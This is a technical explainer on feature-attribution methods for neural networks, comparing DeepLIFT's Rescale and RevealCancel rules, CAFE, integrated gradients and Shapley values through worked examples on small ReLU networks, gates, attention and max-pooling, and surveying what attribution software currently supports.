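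Net scores alone can be misleading. Applying CAFE with $c = 1$ to the minimum network at (1, 3) gives net scores of 0 and 1, so the larger input gets all the credit even though the smaller one determines the output. The separate scores show that the smaller input has a positive and a negative effect of 1, which cancel.

CAFE can also report effects that no input could produce. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x))$ always outputs 0, but at $x = 1$, CAFE with $c = 1$ gives $x$ a score of 1 and the bias a score of −1. This happens because CAFE processes each unit separately, without checking whether the suppressed effect could reach the output. With a reference of 0, RevealCancel correctly gives $x$ a score of 0.

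Rescale has a different problem with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. In an example by Dejl and colleagues, a GELU unit's output rises by 0.11, but Rescale gives its two inputs −5.66 and 5.77, even though the second input could raise the output by at most 0.16. CAFE prevents this by capping the linear estimate at the peak estimate, and with $c = 0$ its net scores are −0.05 and 0.16. RevealCancel gives large scores, 24.56 and −24.44, because the first input alone would have raised the output by about 49.

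The separate scores can also be used to measure conflict across a whole prediction, by taking the smaller of the inputs' total positive and total negative scores. Dejl and colleagues applied the same idea to internal features of image classifiers trained on pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other, where either digit was enough to identify the class. Replacing the bottom digit with a random one generally increased conflict, because the two digits now indicated different classes. Replacing it with a picture of clothing did not, although the classifiers' highest class scores fell by a similar amount in both cases. Measuring conflict might therefore help identify why an input is unusual, but Dejl and colleagues describe this study as exploratory.

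### How common the conflicts are

Dejl and colleagues report that, on average, 49% of the neurons in their multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) had conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. The figure ranged from 31% for a model trained on hospital data to 80% for one trained on home-equity credit applications. For transformers adapted to tables of data, the average was 30%.

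These numbers are estimates based on a proxy, the share of inactive neurons with non-zero inputs. The heart-attack neuron meets this condition, but so does $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1), where both inputs push in the same direction and neither suppresses the other. The true share of neurons with hidden conflicts may therefore be lower. The proxy also doesn't measure how much a suppressed effect would have changed the final prediction.

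### Testing the scores

To test whether conflict-aware scores describe real models better, Dejl and colleagues used infidelity, a measure of how badly the scores predict changes in the output. A program perturbs the input, uses the scores to make a linear prediction of the resulting change, and averages the squared error over many perturbations. Lower values are better. For the heart-attack neuron, we can use three perturbations that remove one or both symptoms:

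| Removed | Actual change in $y$ | Predicted by (0, 0) | Predicted by (0.45, −0.45) | Predicted by (0.9, −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.9 |
| Breathing sign | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean squared error** | | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.27 |

RevealCancel's scores do best here because they spread the error over two perturbations. But in their experiments, Dejl and colleagues used a normalised version of infidelity that ignores the overall scale of the scores, so (0.45, −0.45) and (0.9, −0.9) would tie. The experiments can therefore show whether a method finds the right pattern of scores, but not how much of the suppressed effect to report for this neuron.

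The tests covered seven datasets, with a zero reference for the methods that need one. The larger perturbations added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to continuous features and gave categorical features a 20% chance of being redrawn. For the multilayer perceptrons, the infidelities were:

| Dataset and prediction | Rescale | CAFE, $c = 0.5$ | CAFE, $c = 1$ | Sampled Shapley values |
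|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | 30.24 | 29.85 | 29.75 | 29.98 |
| HELOC, home-equity credit | 36.30 | 30.23 | 29.84 | 31.80 |
| Adult, income | 51.927 | 51.836 | 51.839 | 51.960 |
| German Credit, credit risk | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.097 |
| Titanic, survival | 11.45 | 11.29 | 11.96 | 12.02 |
| MIMIC-IV, deaths after intensive care | 4.86 | 4.50 | 4.97 | 4.82 |
| Covertype, forest type | 1680.12 | 1661.20 | 1687.21 | 1589.68 |

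On HELOC, CAFE with $c = 0.5$ reduced infidelity by 17% compared with Rescale and integrated gradients, which both scored 36.30. The reduction from Rescale was 7% on MIMIC-IV and less than 2% on the other datasets, with no difference on German Credit. On the transformers, CAFE with $c = 0.5$ beat the other fast methods on five of the seven datasets.

Dejl and colleagues suggest that CAFE does well because it captures conflicts. The HELOC result fits this explanation, since that model had the highest share of apparent conflicts. But MIMIC-IV had the lowest share and the second-largest improvement, while German Credit had a share of at least 31% and no improvement. The share of apparent conflicts is evidently a poor guide to how much conflict-aware scores will help.

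Their tests on synthetic data produced much larger differences. Each continuous feature had a binary switch that removed its effect when on. In networks built by hand to compute this exactly, with two continuous features, the typical error was 3.31 for Rescale, 1.66 for CAFE with $c = 0.5$, 1.59 for sampled Shapley values and 0 for CAFE with $c = 1$. The scores treated as correct gave a suppressed feature its full effect and the switch an equal negative score, so the test assumed that an answer like 0.9 is right, rather than one like 0.45. The test confirms that CAFE can recover such scores, but not that users should prefer them to Shapley values.

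### The direct comparison with RevealCancel

Neither set of experiments included RevealCancel as a baseline. Dejl and colleagues explain that the only available implementation was for an old version of TensorFlow that was incompatible with their software, although Koenen and Wright's R package also offers the rule. The infidelity results therefore show that CAFE can improve on Rescale, but not whether it improves on RevealCancel.

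The paper compares the two methods on a small part of a network trained to predict deaths among intensive-care patients. One hidden neuron raises the predicted risk when blood oxygen is low, but greater age and a planned admission counteract this. The interaction with age is medically plausible, because older people can have lower normal oxygen levels. In the example patient, age and the planned admission switched the neuron off.

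Rescale and integrated gradients gave low oxygen a score of 0, while CAFE with $c = 1$ gave it 0.42. CAFE also gave age a positive score of 0.54 and a negative score of 0.27, because age raised the risk through another neuron while suppressing the effect of low oxygen. RevealCancel detected some of the suppressed effects, but Dejl and colleagues consider its results incomplete and imperfect. They again use the full suppressed effect as the standard, and they base this judgement on one patient.

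## Two networks that compute the same function but receive different scores

Rescale and RevealCancel can disagree about one network, but a single rule can also disagree with itself. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks whose outputs are always equal:

$$\begin{aligned}
f(x_1, x_2) &= \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \\
g(x_1, x_2) &= \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).
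\end{aligned}$$

Both networks have two hidden units, one output unit and the same weights. The only difference is that a bias of −1 is on the output unit in $f$ and on the first hidden unit in $g$.

The two networks have equal outputs for every input. If $x_1 \ge 1$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ both equal $x_1 - 1$, so the output units have the same pre-activation. If $x_1 < 1$, the pre-activations differ, but neither is positive, so both networks output 0.

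### Rescale gives two answers

Let the reference be (0, 0) and the actual input (3, 1). Each cell shows the value on the reference, then the value on the input:

| Quantity | In $f$ | In $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit, pre-activation | 0 → 3 | −1 → 2 |
| First hidden unit, activation | 0 → 3 | 0 → 2 |
| Second hidden unit, activation | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Output unit, pre-activation | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
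| Output | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

In $f$, both hidden units have a Rescale multiplier of 1, and the output unit has a multiplier of 1/2. The scores are 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 for $x_1$ and −1 × 1 × ½ = −0.5 for $x_2$. In $g$, the first hidden unit has a multiplier of 2/3 and the other two units have multipliers of 1, so the scores are 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 for $x_1$ and −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 for $x_2$. Both pairs sum to 1.

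The scores differ because of the bias. In $f$, the output unit's pre-activation rises by 2, but the first half of that rise only brings it to the threshold, so Rescale halves the contributions of both inputs. In $g$, the threshold affects only the branch from $x_1$, so the contribution of $x_1$ falls from 3 to 2 and the contribution of $x_2$ stays at −1.

The position of the bias also determines whether the scores jump. If the input moves from (0, 0) towards (3, 1) in a straight line, the output starts to rise at (1.5, 0.5). There the Rescale scores on $g$ jump from 0 and 0 to 0.5 and −0.5, because the output unit's reference pre-activation is 0, the corner of the ReLU. On $f$ the reference pre-activation is −1, so the scores change continuously.

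Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 on both networks. Along the line $(3\alpha, \alpha)$, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$, so the gradient is (0, 0) for the first half and (1, −1) for the second. The average gradient is (½, −½), and multiplying its entries by 3 and 1 gives the scores. The Shapley values are also 1.5 and −0.5.

### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. An attribution method has implementation invariance if it always gives functionally equivalent networks the same scores. They argue that every attribution method should have this property, because assigning credit for an output to the inputs doesn't refer to how the network computes that output. They add that training can end at different weights that give the same function, depending on the initial weights. This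 argument applies well to $f$ and $g$, because the same architecture can implement either one with different weights.

Integrated gradients has implementation invariance because it uses only the gradient of the whole function, and Shapley values have it because they use only the function's outputs. Gradient×input has it too, and gives 3 and −1 on both networks, although these scores add up to 2 instead of 1. Implementation invariance therefore does not guarantee that a method's scores are sensible.

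This property is also not enough to identify integrated gradients uniquely. Sundararajan and colleagues presented their method as the only one of its kind to satisfy a set of axioms, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) cite later counterexamples to that argument in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and prove uniqueness from different sets of axioms.

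Sundararajan and colleagues report that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives different scores on $f$ and $g$. This is true if LRP's denominator omits the bias, in which case the scores equal Rescale's. If the denominator includes the bias, ε-LRP equals gradient×input in ReLU networks and gives scores of 3 and −1 on both $f$ and $g$.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) gives an example with multiplication. Suppose $x_1x_2x_3 = 24$ and each multiplication divides its relevance equally between its two factors. Computing $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives the inputs relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12, while computing $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 with either grouping.

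### Why the chain rule works for derivatives

According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the chain rule makes gradients independent of the implementation, whereas DeepLIFT fails because the chain rule does not hold for ratios of finite differences. Their formula for this failure is wrong, however. For an input $u$, an intermediate quantity $v$ and an output $w$, it amounts to

$$\frac{\Delta w}{\Delta u} \ne \frac{\Delta w}{\Delta v}\cdot\frac{\Delta v}{\Delta u}.$$

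The two sides are equal whenever the denominators are nonzero, because $\Delta v$ cancels. A network with a single input also cannot show the problem, because summation-to-delta requires that input's score to equal the whole change in the output.

The problem arises with two or more inputs. For a tiny step, a differentiable function changes by a weighted sum of the changes in its inputs:

$$dF = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}\,dx_1 + \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2}\,dx_2.$$

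This has to hold for tiny steps in every direction, so only one pair of weights is possible. Any correct way of computing the derivatives gives that pair, including the chain rule applied to either network.

A finite step from (0, 0) to (3, 1) gives only one equation for the two multipliers, $3m_1 + m_2 = 1$. Rescale gives the solution (½, −½) on $f$ and (⅔, −1) on $g$. Each ratio $\Delta h/\Delta z$ is correct for its own unit, but multiplying the ratios along the paths produces a split between the inputs that depends on the intermediate units.

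### Credit for inputs that have no effect

Subtracting $g$ from $f$ gives a network that always outputs 0. Rescale's scores for it are the differences between the scores on $f$ and $g$:

$$1.5 - 2 = -0.5, \qquad -0.5 - (-1) = 0.5.$$

Neither input can change the output, yet both get nonzero scores. Any method that handles weighted sums the way DeepLIFT does has this problem if it gives different scores to the inputs of two equivalent networks.

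The comparison tables by Sarpong and Commey do not show this. One lists Rescale as implementation-invariant. Another lists that property as conditional for DeepLIFT and marks DeepLIFT as always giving zero to an input that has no effect. The networks $f$ and $f - g$ use only weighted sums and ReLUs, and the reference is fixed, so the failures do not come from an unusual architecture.

### RevealCancel depends on the implementation too

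RevealCancel gives the same scores on $f$ and $g$. In $f$, the output unit has a reference pre-activation of −1, a positive part of 3 and a negative part of −1. In $g$, the corresponding numbers are 0, 2 and −1. The ReLU's four outputs are the same in both cases:

| Parts included | Pre-activation in $f$ | Pre-activation in $g$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
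| Negative only | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The positive part therefore gets ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, and the negative part gets ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 2) = −0.5. Each part comes from only one input, so these are also the inputs' scores.

With more inputs, even rearranging a weighted sum can change the scores. Consider

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2 + i_3 - i_4)$$

at (1, 0.5, 1, 2), with a reference of zero. The pre-activation is −0.5, so the output stays at 0. If the unit receives all four inputs directly, its positive part is 2 and its negative part is −2.5. These get credits of 1 and −1, which gives multipliers of 0.5 and 0.4.

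Now let an earlier linear layer compute $u = i_1 - i_2 = 0.5$. The ReLU receives $u$, $i_3$ and $-i_4$, so its positive part is 1.5 and its negative part is −2. These parts receive credits of 0.75 and −0.75, so their multipliers are 0.5 and 0.375. Because $u$ is positive, DeepLIFT's signed Linear rule applies the positive part's multiplier to both $i_1$ and $-i_2$. The score of $i_2$ is now −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 instead of −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2.

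| Version | $i_1$ | $i_2$ | $i_3$ | $i_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs enter the ReLU directly | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Separate layer for $i_1 - i_2$ | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Separate layer for the whole sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, any version | 0.458 | −0.125 | 0.458 | −0.792 |

In the third version, the ReLU receives only one term, −0.5, so RevealCancel has no positive and negative terms to separate and gives the same scores as Rescale. Batch normalization could cause this in practice. At prediction time, it only rescales and shifts each sum. If software treats it as another weighted sum between a layer and its ReLUs, each ReLU receives a single term, and RevealCancel loses its advantage over Rescale at those ReLUs. Folding the normalization into the preceding weights avoids this without changing the network's output.

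Computing $i_1 - i_2$ in a separate layer also causes the kind of jump that comes from sorting terms by their overall sign. As $i_2$ rises past 1, the score of $i_1$ falls abruptly from 0.5 to 0.25, although the output remains 0. When all four inputs enter the ReLU directly, the score of $i_1$ stays at 0.5.

RevealCancel can also give credit to an input that has no effect. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a way to add neurons to an image classifier so that their contributions always cancel. The classifier's outputs stayed the same, but a version of LRP that follows only positive contributions moved nearly all its scores to image regions that could not affect the output. A small network of the same kind is

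$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + p - q), \qquad p = q = \mathrm{ReLU}(9x_2),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are separate neurons. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and it does not depend on $x_2$. The positive-only rule divides the credit between $x_1$ and $p$ in the ratio 1 to 9, so $x_2$ gets 0.9. Rescale correctly gives it 0, since the two paths cancel. RevealCancel uses a multiplier of 0.55 on the positive side and 0.5 on the negative side, so the cancellation is incomplete and $x_2$ gets 9 × 0.55 − 9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

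Reordering the hidden units does not change the scores under either rule, nor does multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Merging or splitting linear layers also leaves the Rescale scores unchanged, because Rescale's multipliers for those layers are the weights.

### Rescale as a modified gradient

Ancona and colleagues prove that Rescale is equivalent to computing a gradient with a different slope at each nonlinear unit. Let $W_p$ be the product of the weights along a path $p$ from input $i$ to the output, and let $r_u = \Delta h_u/\Delta z_u$ be the Rescale multiplier of unit $u$. Then

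$$C_i^{\text{Rescale}} = \Delta x_i \sum_p W_p \prod_{u \in p} r_u.$$

Integrated gradients has a similar form. If $s_u(\alpha)$ is the ordinary slope of unit $u$ at a point on the line from the reference to the input,

$$C_i^{\text{IG}} = \Delta x_i \sum_p W_p \int_0^1 \prod_{u \in p} s_u(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point and then averages the products, whereas Rescale replaces each slope with a single ratio and then multiplies the ratios.

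The path from $x_1$ in $g$ shows why the order matters. Along the line to (3, 1), the hidden unit is on for the last two thirds and the output unit for the last half. Both are on only for the last half, so integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 3 × ½ = 1.5. Rescale uses a multiplier of ⅔ for the hidden unit and 1 for the output unit, which gives 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2.

The output unit's average slope on this line is ½, but Rescale's ratio is 1. The unit's pre-activation starts at 0, falls to −⅓ while only $x_2$ has an effect, and then rises to 1. Rescale uses only the endpoints, 0 and 1, and the ReLU has slope 1 between those values. Using the correct average slopes would not solve the problem either, because their product is ⅔ × ½ = ⅓, whereas the average of the product of the slopes along the line is ½.

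### Integrated gradients one layer at a time

*A General Taylor Framework* describes Rescale as a layer-wise version of integrated gradients. By the paper's theorem, the two methods give the same scores if we treat one unit as the output and the previous layer's activations as the inputs. Rescale then uses the chain rule to combine these scores across layers.

In $g$, the hidden activations go from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Integrated gradients, applied to the output unit alone, follows the straight line between these points. But when the network's inputs move in a straight line, the hidden activations first go from (0, 0) to (0, ⅓) and then to (2, 1), a bend that the layer-wise calculation leaves out.

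*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* also states the equivalence for one layer at a time, although its summary table gives Rescale and integrated gradients the same formula. The two methods can give different scores on a whole network, even a smooth one. Let $y = (x_1^2 + x_2)^2$, with one unit squaring $x_1$ and another squaring the sum. At (1, 1) with a reference of zero, the output is 4. Rescale gives 2 to each input, while integrated gradients gives 7/3 to $x_1$ and 5/3 to $x_2$. The difference comes from the term $2x_1^2x_2$, which integrated gradients divides in the ratio 2 to 1 and Rescale divides equally.

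The two methods are guaranteed to agree if, on every path through the network, at most one unit's slope changes as the input moves from the reference to its actual value. The units before that one then behave linearly, so its average slope equals the Rescale ratio, as in the saturated network. The other slopes on the path are constant, so averaging before or after multiplying gives the same result. This condition holds in $f$, where only the output unit switches on, but not in $g$, where the path from $x_1$ contains two units that switch.

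This condition holds for every network with a single layer of nonlinear units. It also holds for ReLU networks without biases when the reference is zero, because the pre-activations then grow in proportion to the input and none changes sign.

Sarpong and Commey state that the two methods agree in the limit of small input changes. For smooth units, both approach the gradient times the difference-from-reference. In a ReLU network, their scores are identical if the change is so small that no unit switches on or off after the input leaves the reference. But a typical reference, such as an all-black image, is far from the input, so this limit is of little use for predicting scores in practice. Sarpong and Commey also exclude networks with skip connections. This is stricter than necessary, because adding two activations is a weighted sum. The minimum network has a direct connection from $i_1$ to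 the output, and the two methods agree on it.

Theory therefore does not determine how closely the methods match on a deep trained network, but Ancona and colleagues found that the results were usually close in their experiments.

### Should scores depend on how the network computes?

One can object that implementation invariance rules out useful information. Two networks with the same outputs may work differently inside, and someone studying the mechanism may want scores that show the difference. The threshold applies to the combined evidence from both inputs in $f$, but to $x_1$ alone in $g$. Rescale's scores reflect this difference, while integrated gradients gives both networks the same scores.

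Descriptions of propagation methods give this objection some support. *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning* (2024) says that these methods treat a prediction as the output of a computational graph instead of a function, so their explanations are specific to that graph. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that using a model's structure, together with suitable propagation rules, produces good explanations with little computation. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) defines attribution as invariant to the implementation but acknowledges that methods could depend on it.

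*Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that without invariance, scores may encode unimportant details of the model's structure instead of its actual decision surface. The four-input ReLU supports this concern, because computing $i_1 - i_2$ in a separate layer hardly counts as a different mechanism but changes RevealCancel's scores. RevealCancel also gives $f$ and $g$ identical scores even though their thresholds are in different places. A difference in scores is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a meaningful difference in mechanism.

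Input scores are also a poor record of a mechanism. A reader cannot tell from the scores 2 and −1 that $g$ has a threshold on $x_1$. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a complete trace of the computation is always available but is usually too long and unilluminating to be a good explanation. Scores for hidden units are more detailed than input scores and shorter than a complete trace, and they can differ between $f$ and $g$ without violating implementation invariance. If we treat the hidden activations $a$ and $b$ as the inputs, the rest of $f$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$ and the rest of $g$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. These are different functions, so even integrated gradients can give them different scores.

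For scores on the original inputs, invariance matters most when comparing models. Suppose someone retrains $f$ and gets $g$. In both networks, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 while $x_1$ stays at 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But the Rescale score of $x_2$ at (3, 1) changes from −0.5 to −1, which makes the new network look twice as sensitive to $x_2$.

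## A product of two units: gates, pooling and what current software computes

In the networks so far, every nonlinear unit had a single input, its pre-activation. Many networks also multiply activations by each other, and Rescale's ratio $\Delta h/\Delta z$ doesn't cover a product, which has two inputs. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

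Call the two factors $a$ and $b$. Let the reference be (0, 0) and the actual input (3, 2):

| Quantity | On the reference (0, 0) | On the input (3, 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - 1$ | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| $a$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $b$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $h = ab$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The Rescale multipliers of the two ReLUs are 2/3 and 1. Ancona and colleagues' version of DeepLIFT changes the slopes of one-input nonlinearities and uses ordinary derivatives everywhere else. The derivative of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b = 2$, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is $a = 2$, so the scores are

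$$C(x_1, h) = 3 \times \tfrac23 \times 2 = 4, \qquad C(x_2, h) = 2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4.$$

The contributions add up to 8, but the output rose by only 4. Integrated gradients gives 8/3 and 4/3, which add up to 4. In 2017 experiments, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients on recurrent networks with such products and produced no meaningful results on them.

### The product rule

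The error has a simple form. With ordinary derivatives, the factors get $b\,\Delta a$ and $a\,\Delta b$, and

$$b\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta b = \Delta h + \Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

The sum of the scores is therefore too large by $\Delta a\,\Delta b$, which is 4 in the example. There is no error if only one factor changes. For a product of ten factors that all start at 0, the scores would add up to ten times the correct total.

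Shrikumar and colleagues had already given a rule for products in the 2016 preprint. Writing each factor as its reference value plus its difference gives

$$\Delta h = (a^0 + \Delta a)(b^0 + \Delta b) - a^0b^0 = b^0\,\Delta a + a^0\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

The first term comes from the change in $a$ alone and the second from the change in $b$ alone. The third needs both changes, and the rule gives half of it to each factor:

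$$m(a, h) = b^0 + \tfrac12\Delta b, \qquad m(b, h) = a^0 + \tfrac12\Delta a.$$

Each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. In the example, both multipliers are 1, so the score is 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 for $x_1$ and 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for $x_2$, for a total of 4.

This is the two-player Shapley formula applied to a product. If $a$ changes first, the output changes by $b^0\,\Delta a$. If $a$ changes second, the output changes by $b\,\Delta a$. The average is $\tfrac12(b^0 + b)\,\Delta a$, the same score as above. Because each factor depends on only one input here, the scores 2 and 2 are also the exact Shapley values of the whole network.

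Integrated gradients gives the same split for a product on its own. It gives a different split on this network because $a$ stays at 0 for the first third of the line from (0, 0) to (3, 2), while $b$ rises from the start.

The preprint calls these multipliers "viable choices", since other splits of the joint term also preserve the total. The rule's result depends on how a program groups the factors of a longer product. With a reference of zero, the rule divides the product $x_1x_2x_3 = 24$ as unevenly as layer-wise relevance propagation did in the earlier example, whereas the Shapley values are 8 each.

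### Gates in recurrent networks

Products are central to the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory from step to step. Its memory $c_t$ at step $t$ is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is new content. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are sigmoid units that determine how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a similar design.

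Shrikumar and colleagues named these gates as a reason for developing DeepLIFT. Rescale deals with the nearly flat slope of an open or closed gate, but the credit still has to pass through the product. Despite the preprint's rule, kundajelab now describes multiplication by gates as something that DeepLIFT "was not designed for", and compares three ways in which other software handles it:

- DeepExplain, the software by Ancona and colleagues, uses ordinary gradients.
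- DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT-style scores over many references, uses a rule based on Shapley values that preserves the total.
- Poerner and colleagues (2018) treat the gate as a fixed weight and give all the credit to the activation it multiplies.

We can compare them on two changes to a gated value. In the first, the value goes from 0 to 10 and the gate from 0.5 to 0.9, so the output rises from 0 to 9. In the second, the value stays at 10 while the gate closes from 0.9 to 0.1, so the output falls from 9 to 1. Each cell gives the score of the value, then that of the gate:

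| Treatment | Both change (output +9) | Only the gate changes (output −8) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | 9 and 4 | 0 and −8 |
| Product rule | 7 and 2 | 0 and −8 |
| Gate as a weight | 9 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Treating the gate as a weight works in the first case because the value's reference is 0. In the second case it misses the whole effect. The value hasn't changed, so its score is zero whatever the multiplier, and the gate gets no score because it is treated as a weight. In a sentence classifier, this method could miss the effect of a word whose only role is to make the network forget an earlier word.

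Arguably, a gate carries no content of its own and should get no credit. Giving it no credit suits a user who wants to know which content reached the output, but not one who wants to know why that content got through. kundajelab has not studied whether the approach is appropriate. Poerner and colleagues found DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation the most consistent of the methods they tested on language tasks, but they did not test DeepSHAP, so their results don't show which treatment of gates is better.

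### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply activations in their attention layers. For each position in a text, an attention layer computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every position. A softmax turns the results into weights $p_j$, and the layer outputs the weighted sum $\sum_j p_j v_j$ of the positions' value vectors. Queries, keys, weights and values all depend on the input, so both the dot products and the weighted sum involve products of two changing quantities.

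Meta's source code for Captum now contains rules for these operations. For a matrix multiplication, it uses the preprint's product rule, with each matrix multiplied by the average of the other's reference and actual values. It breaks the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division, and applies the two-player formula to the division. Suppose an exponential rises from 1 to 3 and the sum it belongs to rises from 2 to 4. The weight then goes from 1/2 to 3/4. The numerator gets

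$$\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac32 - \tfrac12\Big) + \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac34 - \tfrac14\Big) = 0.75,$$

and the denominator gets −0.5, for a total of 0.25.

A numerical precaution in Captum can stop the scores from adding up to the change in the weight. To avoid huge exponentials, Captum first subtracts the largest logit from all the logits, which leaves the weights unchanged. It then corrects each logit's multiplier by the ratio of the logit's change after the subtraction to its original change. Suppose the logits go from (0, 0) to (ln 3, 0), so that the first weight again rises from 0.5 to 0.75. After the subtraction, the actual logits are (0, −ln 3), and the whole change appears in the second logit. The correction therefore sets the first logit's multiplier to 0, and the second logit's score is 0 because that logit didn't originally change. The scores add up to 0 instead of 0.25. This can happen only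 when a logit equals its reference value and the largest logit changes. SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, an older version of DeepSHAP's TensorFlow code, uses the same correction.

Captum's list of operations also omits PyTorch's fused attention function, which computes the whole attention step in one call, and its built-in layer normalization, which divides activations by their standard deviation. Transformers that call these functions therefore keep the ordinary gradients for them. If a model performs the same calculations as separate multiplications, divisions and softmaxes, Captum applies the DeepLIFT rules.

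### Max-pooling

Max-pooling, common in image networks, outputs the largest activation in a small region. It causes trouble when different activations are largest on the reference and on the actual input. Consider a region with two activations that go from (4, 1) to (2, 3). The output falls from 4 to 3, and the methods disagree about which activation is responsible:

| Rule | First activation (4 → 2) | Second activation (1 → 3) | Sum |
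|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2016 preprint | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Max-pooling in Captum and DeepSHAP | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two-player Shapley value | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The ordinary gradient goes entirely to the activation that is largest for the current input. That activation rose by 2, so it gets a score of 2 even though the output fell.

The preprint's rule also selects the activation that is largest now, but sets its multiplier to $\Delta y/\Delta x$, where $\Delta x$ is the change in that activation and $y$ is the pool's output. The scores then sum to $\Delta y$, but here the rule gives a negative score to an activation that rose, even though raising an activation can never lower a maximum. If the second activation had also been 3 in the reference, the rule would divide −1 by 0.

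If a max-pooling output rises, Captum and DeepSHAP credit the activation that is largest on the actual input, and if it falls, they credit the one that was largest on the reference. This avoids division by zero, because a maximum can rise only if the new largest activation rose, and can fall only if the old one fell.

The Shapley value also credits the second activation for keeping the output from falling to 2. The paper that introduced SHAP proposed a Shapley rule for maxima, but kundajelab notes that it does not scale well to large regions.

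Captum does use the two-player formula when a model takes the maximum or minimum of two arrays directly. The same pair of numbers can therefore get scores of −1.5 and 0.5 in such a model, but −1 and 0 in one that uses a pooling layer. Similarly, for the minimum network at (3, 1), Captum gives (0, 1) if the network uses a ReLU, but (0.5, 0.5), the same as RevealCancel, if it calls PyTorch's minimum function.

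The preprint has a separate rule for maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. The rule averages each input's weight along the straight line from the reference to the actual input. For the pool above, it would give contributions of −1.5 and 0.5, because the first activation is largest for three quarters of the line. Max-pooling is a special case of maxout, so the preprint's two rules contradict each other.

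The problem disappears if all the activations in a pooling region are equal on the reference, as they usually are for a blank image. The activation that is largest on the actual input then has the same reference value as the pooling output, so its change equals the output's change and the ordinary gradient is correct. kundajelab reports that non-uniform references have not caused noticeable problems with pooling.

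### What current software supports

Most software computes Rescale scores by overriding gradients, a shortcut that doesn't suit RevealCancel for the reasons given in the section on the minimum network. The kundajelab code instead rebuilds the model from layers that store a positive and a negative multiplier. This lets it support both rules but limits which models it can convert.

| Software | Works with | Rules for one-input units |
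|---|---|---|
| kundajelab's DeepLIFT | Keras 2 models, tested with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14.0 | Rescale and RevealCancel |
| DeepExplain | TensorFlow | Rescale |
| Captum | PyTorch | Rescale |
| SHAP's DeepExplainer | TensorFlow and Keras, with preliminary PyTorch support | Rescale |
| innsight | torch, keras and neuralnet models in R | Rescale and RevealCancel |

According to Captum's documentation, RevealCancel will be supported in "later releases". For now, anyone who wants to use the rule has to install old versions of Keras and TensorFlow or use the R package innsight, by Koenen and Wright. innsight also accepts models from other libraries, with some restrictions, if the user describes them as a list of layers.

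Until recently, Captum applied its rules only to layers defined as PyTorch modules, not to operations written as plain functions, such as `torch.exp(x)`. Its current code intercepts many of these operations during the forward pass, including multiplication, division, ReLU and max-pooling. It still can't intercept the sigmoid and tanh units inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM and GRU, so users have to implement those networks themselves. It also raises an error if a network uses the same activation module twice, which users can fix by creating a separate module for each use.

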